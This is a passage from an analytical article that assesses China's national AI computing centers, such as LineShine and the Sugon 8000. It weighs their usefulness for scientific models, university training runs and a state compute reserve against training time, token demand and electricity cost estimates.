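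The case for the centers is much stronger in scientific AI, where the models are small. Training UMA, a leading model of the forces between atoms, took 21 days on 256 Nvidia H200s. The H200 has the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, so LineShine's measured training speed is equivalent to running about 15 such jobs at once. A national share of 0.4% doesn't matter to a materials scientist who needs a few hundred GPUs for three weeks.

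Henan Daily reports several applications of this kind at the Zhengzhou center. The center and a provincial institute released a geological model meant to help find minerals. The center also worked with the provincial environmental monitoring agency to put an AI system into routine use. The system forecasts wind and fine-particle pollution and issues warnings automatically. The newspaper does not report how much computing these projects used or how well they work. Projects of this size would suit a regional center even if it never trained a large language model.

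Universities could benefit similarly. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. One percent of LineShine could do that in about two months at the measured speed per chip. On the Sugon 8000, 1,000 cards could do it in a week at 30% MFU. 赵 reports that teams can apply for up to about that many cards, so a university group could train a model of this size if it could keep them for a week.

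Without such a grant, the group would pay up to 0.8 million yuan at the estimated retail price. The centers' importance to universities therefore depends mostly on how many large grants they award, but no public record gives that number.

The state might also value the machines as a reserve for emergencies or for work it does not want to give to a private company. The Sugon 8000 is big enough for this. Li Bin, the Sugon executive, told 杨 that if the whole machine ran finished models, it could serve 5% to 10% of China's current demand for tokens. By that estimate, 10 to 20 such machines could serve the country, using 22% to 45% of the AI compute that China had in June. The estimate seems believable, since some of the remaining compute is needed to train models and some is idle.

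The speed per card is believable too. In March 2026, China's models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day, according to 大象新闻. To handle 5% to 10% of that, each of the 100,000 cards would need to process 800 to 1,600 tokens per second. Modern software can reach such speeds by handling many requests together, at least with models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. But demand has probably risen since March. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) summarizes a report by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that describes an exponential surge in token use driven by AI agents.

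LineShine's poor efficiency would not rule it out as a reserve for training. Training a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro on it would take about 67,000 megawatt-hours, assuming the 20,480 nodes draw as much power as they do on the main benchmark. At an assumed 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost roughly 35 million yuan. H100s would use about an eighth as much electricity, but a government that badly wanted the model could easily afford the difference. The bigger problem would be that scientists would lose the use of the machine for 73 days, a fifth of the year.

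The state could also use idle capacity elsewhere. According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), computing facilities nationwide were 71.4% utilized in mid-2026. If that rate applied to AI hardware, about 625 exaflop/s would have been idle, as much as 57 LineShines. The government could not combine all of this into one cluster, because the idle chips are of many types and spread across many sites, and data centers always need some spare capacity. But matching LineShine would take only one or two suitable commercial clusters.

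Computing may be in short supply despite this utilization rate. Dong Longfei, a senior vice president at the chip designer Moore Threads, told 杨 that demand exceeded supply, though he has an interest in saying so because his company sells chips. A developer who needs 10,000 matching accelerators cannot use idle capacity spread across a hundred small data centers. A large, uniform cluster is therefore more valuable than its share of the national total suggests, and the Sugon 8000 offers about ten clusters of 10,000 accelerators each.

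LineShine is also large and uniform, but just one of those ten clusters would train a language model about as fast, on hardware much closer to an ordinary GPU.
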